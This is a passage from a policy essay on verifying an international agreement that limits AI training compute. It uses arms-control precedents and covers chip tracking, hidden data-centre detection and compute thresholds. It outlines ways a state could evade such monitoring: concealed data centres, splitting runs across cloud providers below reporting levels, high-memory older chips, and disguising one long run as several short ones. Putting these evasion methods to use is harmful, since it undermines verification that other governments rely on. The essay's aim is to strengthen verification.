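Biological weapons are also unusually hard to monitor. In War on the Rocks, Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and has one purpose, while the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places AI data centres between the two, because outsiders can see the building but can't tell whether the chips inside are doing permitted research, commercial work or military work.

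### Two nuclear programmes

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and accepted IAEA inspections of the facilities it declared. During the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Baker writes that the programme was discovered only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up the programme, and inspectors destroyed or removed what they found. A US-led search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had not restarted it.

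Late proof worked against Iraq, but only because it had already lost a war over something else, its invasion of Kuwait. Iraq's deception also hurt it in 2003, when the United States and Britain justified their invasion partly by claiming that it had revived its nuclear programme. Iraq truthfully denied this, but few governments were inclined to trust a state that had lied about the same subject before.

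Baker reports the usual explanations for the gap in the IAEA's original rules: negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them, that most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry by themselves, and that governments would never accept inspectors with wide access. After 1991 the agency began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. It also drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places in each state that ratifies it, generally at 24 hours' notice.

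The Additional Protocol's record is good but limited. As of 2023, Baker knew of no state that had built or run secret facilities for making nuclear fuel while the protocol applied to it. Inspectors used the protocol to find uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain them. But clearing a country is slow. For 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

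The discovery in North Korea came much faster and achieved less. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Within months, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. This was 14 years before the country's first nuclear test, while the IAEA's goals for timely detection are measured in months. North Korea refused to open two suspected waste sites and in 1993 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Instead, it froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, which probably delayed a bomb by several years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003, claiming that only one day of its 1993 notice period remained, and tested a bomb in 2006.

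Other governments knew about the violation in time but had no effective response they were willing to use. North Korea could shell Seoul from across the border, and diplomacy and sanctions did not change its leaders' minds. In the terms of Gan's game, they seem to have valued a detected breakout (R) more than compliance (C). By the game's formula, deterring them would have required a chance of timely discovery above 100%, which no inspection system could provide.

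North Korea's exit also matters for the withdrawal clause of an AI agreement. The NPT lets a party leave at three months' notice. If an AI agreement had the same clause, the state in the example could give notice in January, leave in April and no longer be bound by any ban on using its new model. Under the general law of treaties, it would still be responsible for having broken the limit while it was a member. The agreement would need a term that continues the ban on using prohibited models after withdrawal.

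### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its intrusive inspections stopped in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had probably begun developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and had begun flight tests later that decade.

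Coats described how Russia had disguised the tests. It first flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could pass as lawful, and analysts could see the breach only when they put the two together. A developer that reports one long training run as several short ones would exploit the same kind of rule.

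The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, 26 years after the treaty took effect. Baker finds the timing ambiguous but tentatively judges American monitoring adequate. By the American account, Russia deployed the missile more than two years after the accusation. This could count as timely detection even under Nitze's "effective" standard, if the United States had been able to use the time. It tried talks and later restricted exports to companies involved in making the missile. Russia denied the charge and said the missile's range was just under 500 km.

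In August 2019 the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the treaty ended. Russia kept the missile that had violated it. The American withdrawal freed Russia from the rule it had broken, and suspending a whole AI agreement would do the same for a violator.

### Tests that other countries can detect from afar

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles, and instruments in other countries can detect both. Governments therefore don't have to wait for a defector to reveal a forbidden explosion, and they have been able to rely much less on declarations.

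The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year concerned small underground tests, where this advantage reached its limit. According to TIME's chronology, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960, when the Soviet Union offered three, and the Soviet Union withdrew its offer the next year. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962. The gap had narrowed from 17 inspections to four, but the two sides still could not agree.

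The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Negotiators had banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The disagreement over inspections can't explain all of these tests, because some of those countries would not have joined a full ban. Negotiators of an AI agreement face a similar temptation to limit only the training runs that satellites and power meters would reveal.

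A worldwide network now monitors for nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The CTBTO, the organisation that runs the network, has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to a statement by Floyd of 6 February 2026.

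Below that size the advantage disappears. In February 2026 US officials accused China of carrying out a secret test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which a State Department official thought was almost certainly an explosion. According to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*, another official said China had muffled the blast. Opponents of a test ban had warned about this method in the 1960s. The CTBTO found two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and said it could not confidently determine their cause from its data alone. The head of seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, told NPR that the signal was weak, came from a single station and might have been natural. China denies the test and says the United States wants a pretext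 to resume its own tests.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: a nuclear test too small for the monitoring network to detect, a test its analysts missed, or no test at all. Inspectors on the ground might settle the question, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for them, is not in force because nine required states have not ratified it. Even if it were in force, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's executive council would have to approve an inspection.

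Countries can get better at detecting treaty violations. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment aimed at recognising low-yield nuclear tests more reliably, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Monitors of AI training would have to improve just to keep up with more efficient training methods.

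### What a trained model shares with these cases

Early detection did not guarantee a good outcome. Inspectors caught North Korea within months, but it still built a bomb. The CFC-11 breach largely ended even though it was not announced for about five years. Four other features seem to matter more.

One is a signal that persists. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about half a century, and scientists anywhere can measure it. They could see emissions fall as well as rise, so other countries didn't have to rely on China's word that production had stopped. No comparable measurement can show whether Russia closed its biological weapons programme. Model weights last indefinitely, but on drives that outsiders can't see. If the developer publishes the weights, investigators can look for traces of the chips that trained them, as Unemployment Labs did. If a ministry keeps them, the other parties must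 again rely on defectors and accidents.

Whether the harm can be reversed also matters. Iraq had no bomb in 1991, so destroying its equipment ended the danger, whereas North Korea has kept both its weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. The foam is the closest parallel to copies of a model, since nobody will collect it all, but it holds a fixed amount of gas, while a single surviving copy of the weights can become thousands. Iraq is the better comparison for shutting down large-scale use, because inspectors can find and dismantle a data centre, as they can an enrichment plant.

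The CFC-11 producers were apparently private companies, and China could punish them without giving up much that it valued, since other chemicals could do the same job in foam. In the other proven or alleged breaches, the government itself was the violator. An AI company that exceeded the limit on its own might resemble the CFC-11 producers, provided its government did not want the model. The ministries in the example would resemble the Soviet military.

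The other governments also need a response they can use. Iraq's military defeat gave them one. Against North Korea and Russia, the available measures were too weak or too dangerous. If the United States or China were proved to have trained a prohibited model, the other governments would probably face the same problem, unless the agreement had given them something to withhold, such as chips.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, which are well known mostly because someone discovered the breach. Baker points out that the public would not know about a secret that a state had kept well enough. The CFC-11 case had all four favourable features, at least in part, so it can't show which of them mattered or whether three would have been enough. It is also the only commercial case here. The American accusations against Russia and China remain disputed, and the 2003 accusation against Iraq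 was wrong.

| Case | When the breach began | How and when it surfaced | Response | Did the breach end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the convention took effect | Anthrax outbreak in 1979, defector in 1989, official admission in 1992 | Questions, then visits to some sites | Officially in 1992, but the United States disputes it |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | 1980s | Inspections after the 1991 war | Forced dismantling, and the Additional Protocol for other states | Yes |
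| North Korea's plutonium | By 1992, with a false declaration | First IAEA inspections, 1992 | Negotiations, a freeze from 1994, sanctions | No. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Late 2000s, by the US account | US accusation, 2014 | Talks, export restrictions, US withdrawal in 2019 | No. The treaty ended and Russia kept the missile |
| CFC-11 production | About 2013 | Atmospheric measurements, announced in 2018 | Chinese inspections, monitoring and higher penalties | Largely, by 2019, though the foam still leaks |
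| Alleged Chinese nuclear test | June 2020, if it happened | US accusation, February 2026 | Denial, with no inspection available | Unproven |

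## Controls on chips before a run starts

Outsiders could prove most of those breaches only after the violator had what the treaty forbade. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, so some researchers would rather control the chips to prevent forbidden runs from starting. Scher and colleagues, who drafted their agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), write that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". They argue that once such a model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures.

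A state that expects discovery and punishment may never start a dangerous run, so ex ante controls are not the only way to prevent one. But deterrence fails with a government that misjudges the odds of being caught or doesn't mind the penalty. Even that government can't train a large model without chips, so the case for ex ante controls depends on whether they can keep enough chips out of its hands.

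### From the factory to the data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any chips that could be used to break an agreement must be supervised. It gives inspectors three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding undeclared chips that already exist, and making sure that supervised chips aren't used for forbidden training.

New chips are the easiest to track because almost all advanced ones depend on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, three companies make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow each chip through production, testing, packaging and installation in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Broken chips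 would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state couldn't keep working chips by reporting them as broken.

For existing chips, each government would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Each government would hand over a register with locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

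A developer that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would first have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model, which would limit how far a state could improve a model after stopping its training just short of the main limit. During a run, the agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause. If inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre was computing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

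Under these rules, a state could hardly carry out the example's run on declared chips, because its rival's inspector would have to sign the approval. It would instead need 32,000 unregistered H100-equivalents. Undeclared clusters of up to 16 would be legal but slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even on optimistic assumptions about their speed. A cluster of 10,000 would be 625 times as fast.

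Koopmanschap and Barten expect two of the three tasks to stay manageable, because each has a drastic fallback. Inspectors can have a known data centre's power cut if they lose confidence in it, and governments can halt chip production if inspectors lose track of new chips, but neither fallback works on a hidden data centre.

The fallbacks also depend on cooperation between rivals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging chip industry, so tracking its new chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or the legal and commercial obstacles, which they say may get in the way before the technical limits do.

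### How quickly a hidden site could finish

The other parties' chance of stopping a run in a hidden data centre depends on how long the run takes. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

| Size of the run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
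| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

These times could easily be shorter. Scher and colleagues assume that lower-precision arithmetic makes each chip two and a half times as fast. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months.

If inspectors find a site with 10,000 H100s a month after it starts work, a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP is only a tenth done, and they can end it. But a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP is already finished, and somebody may have copied the weights to another building. In that case, controls that were meant to work in advance depend on evidence gathered afterwards. The site's chips never ran the snapshot system that Shavit proposes, so the inspectors have to establish what the site trained and where the weights went from whatever records the operators failed to destroy. They also need a rule that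 forbids using the model.

Proposals set very different limits on training compute. Of those that Koopmanschap and Barten list, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban only those above 10²⁷. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s would pass the lower limit after a month and the higher one after eight years.

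A high limit is not as easy to enforce as that suggests, because the important time is how long the state needs to train a dangerous model. If models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, the hidden site needs 290 days to produce one, whatever limit the agreement sets. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the run is illegal from the third day, so the other parties have more than nine months to stop a proven violation. However, far smaller sites can break a low limit.

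*A Narrow Path* would also limit each data centre to 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes more than three years. This limit would slow large training runs at sites that inspectors know about, and the 16-chip limit on undeclared clusters would slow anyone who obeys it. Neither would slow a government that has already decided to build a secret data centre.

### Which sites could escape notice

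Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models take less computing, locating hidden capacity will be the first task to fail. They estimate that outsiders can find most data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection gets much harder below that size.

Cooling is the main clue to a large AI data centre. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat, which usually takes a row of cooling towers to remove. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few US commercial buildings of that size have even one cooling tower. With 1,000 H100s, the operator can use the kind of cooling unit found on hospitals and supermarkets. With 100, the installation fits in a shipping container about 12 metres long.

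Electricity records lose their value in the same way. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, although a bitcoin mine or a paper mill can look similar, but a load of 100 kilowatts could belong to any of millions of businesses. An operator can also stay out of the electricity company's records by generating its own power. Vibration may reveal underground sites, but the sensors have to be nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

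Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if a state actively hides them, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The 32,000 H100-equivalents in the example are well within that range.

The number of chips unaccounted for gives a rough ceiling on how many could be used for secret training. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in total. Epoch AI has searched for only the largest data centres, and those it has located hold about 15% of the chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though the location of these chips isn't always known. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further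 work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

If those million chips were as fast as H100s, they could fill the example's data centre about thirty times. This is an upper bound on what someone could be hiding, and nobody has shown that a hidden cluster exists. Scher and colleagues think large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but governments may start building them once they see the military value of AI. The opportunity to hide chips is greatest before an agreement begins. If inspectors could track every new chip from then on, the hidden stock could only shrink.

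The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on one analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than public research, which suggests that they are too pessimistic about small sites. They add that little is known about how well a state could hide a data centre, so they may be too optimistic about large ones.

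Scher and colleagues also think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but expect them to have difficulty below 100. Their draft requires governments to register anything above 16. To close the gap, they rely on each government to search its own territory, using chip sellers' records and interviews with technicians who build data centres. That could work well against a company or a criminal group, but in the example, the government responsible for the search built the data centre itself.

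Foreign inspectors could make a challenge inspection of a suspected site only if the draft's governing council approved it unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours of approval, and a country would have to accept at most 20 such visits a year. If a hidden site of 1,000 H100s looked no different from a thousand other buildings, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of including it, so inspectors would need a tip.

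Many of the same obstacles apply to finding any undeclared data centre, so inspectors may do better to start from the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips for this reason, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their report adds that many data centres don't train AI. If a batch of 32,000 chips went missing, the other parties could learn that a secret data centre exists before they know where it is.

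### Many small sites

A state might also avoid having a large site by using *distributed training*, in which separate groups of chips each work on part of the training data and combine their results over the internet. Under MIRI's draft, groups that train a model together count as one cluster, so this would already be illegal. But an inspector who found one group of 16 chips would have trouble proving that it was part of a larger cluster.

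MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that governments also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The original limit counted only speed, so an evader could have used older chips that are slower but have plenty of memory. About 50 of Nvidia's older A100s are as fast as 16 H100s but can hold some 4,000 GB. In MIRI's simulation, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The network would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and any of those technicians could report it.

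A network that large would be very hard to keep secret. But the estimate comes from a summary of a forthcoming report and extrapolates from small experiments to sizes nobody has tried. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic. It notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and warns that if the technique keeps improving, large training runs might no longer be physically detectable within a decade. It also describes a simpler way to avoid detection, by dividing a run among several cloud companies so that each company's share stays below the level it must report. The companies could catch this only by comparing their records.

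A 10-billion-parameter model is one-fiftieth the size of the 500-billion-parameter model used as an earlier example. The startups also had no need to hide. For now, a state with a large building and loyal staff would probably find one concealed data centre easier than ten thousand small ones.

### Limits that have to keep falling

The earlier illustration assumed that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that it has fallen faster, to a third each year. At that rate, in under five years a state could match the example's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model using less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within even MIRI's limit.

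After only two years, a sixteen-week run would need about 3,600 H100-equivalents, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

Hidden chips wear out, which helps inspectors, but not fast enough to offset the fall in the computing needed to train a prohibited model. If a fifth of a state's secret chips failed each year while the computing needed fell to a third of the previous year's level, the remaining chips could train 2.4 times as many such models each year as the year before.

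Defenders of compute thresholds have an answer to some of this, but they had a different use in mind. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024 about domestic regulation, defends thresholds only as a first filter, which Heim and Koessler also favour. It argues that testing every new model instead would burden small companies, and that regulators could account for improvements made after the main training run by counting more kinds of computing or adding a test of a model's abilities.

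This is convincing as a defence of a first filter. If a filter misses a dangerous model, tests or complaints may still catch it later, whereas a treaty limit that is too high makes the dangerous run legal. Transformer also dismisses the fear of secret runs, arguing that a company would hardly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to its government about it. But the state in the example is spending that much of its own money on a run and lying to other governments about it.

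The alternative is to slow the fall in computing needs. MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient, including work on distributed training, and would send auditors into organisations that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and suggest that a few hundred of them matter most. Inspectors could interview that many. But the researchers admit that a small group working on ordinary computers could escape notice, and they would prefer not to restrict research at all. If the restrictions only halved the speed of progress, so that each year's requirement was 58% of the previous year's, the example's model would come within the limit after nearly ten years instead of five.

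### What inspectors would learn

Thorough inspection may also reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but that the same monitoring can expose a state to attack or pressure. When no level of monitoring can show compliance without creating that danger, states prefer to keep arming. They find this pattern in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 war, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

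Daley borrows a comparison of missile silos and fermenters from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which shows why inspectors have to look closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are alike. Their *Dual Use Deception* (2023) adds that if the technology is also built into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, close inspection exposes unrelated secrets. AI chips seem to have this problem too, because the same data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency.

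Under MIRI's draft, a developer would have to show its training code, which is among its most valuable secrets, to officials of an international body before a medium-sized run. The body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. To limit the damage, Scher and colleagues propose that officials see the data under supervision and that inspectors be barred from carrying storage devices out of the building. Sensitive sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. However, a government would want to put a secret run in a military data centre with few foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues also concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

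Better hardware could reduce the need for visitors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to report on their own use, and secure enough to resist a state that is trying to cheat, are two to five years away.

Evidence collected for later use can require less disclosure than controls applied before a run. If developers keep their own records and the other parties hold only hashes of them, no foreign official reads the code unless someone makes an accusation. This protects secrets but doesn't reduce preparation much, since a system like Shavit's still needs special firmware and a list of every chip.

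Controls applied before a run also differ in how much they reveal. Tracking a chip from the factory shows that a country owns it and roughly where it is, but not what it computes. That information is still sensitive, because saboteurs could use a list of data centres to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the 1991 START treaty. Approving each run is far more intrusive, because inspectors have to look at the code before they can judge the run.

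### Early controls that help late evidence

An agreement could use this difference by closely controlling the number and location of chips, and leaving most questions about particular runs until there is a reason to ask them. Chip controls may not prevent every hidden data centre, but they can make the ones that get built smaller and slower.

Suppose controls on new chips and a search for old ones cut the example's hidden stock from 32,000 chips to 3,200. The run would then take 160 weeks instead of 16. With the minimum rate of monitoring needed for deterrence at the start of Gan's pause, the chance of a finding before the run ends would rise from 11% to 69%. A smaller site would probably give fewer signs, but the chance would still be 44% if that halved the rate of findings. More engineers would also have time to change their minds over the three years.

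The state could respond by waiting for better training methods, or by adopting them partway through a run, to finish sooner. The gain from fewer hidden chips therefore lasts only as long as the parties keep lowering the limit or slowing research progress.

Limiting the number of declared chips would also make Gan's response window shrink more slowly. MIRI's draft would let the governing council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. The cap would need to apply to both countries, because a cap that let the weaker side catch up could make the agreement less stable than no cap. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring Gan's original follower.

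A register of chips would also strengthen the engineer's evidence in December. If the documents include serial numbers, other governments can look them up in minutes, without access to the model. If the state had reported a chip as destroyed or installed in a university, its use for training in a secret building would mean the report was false. If the chips were never registered because the state bought them before the agreement began, the lookup would show that they were missing from the register, and the manufacturer's sales records might show which company took delivery.
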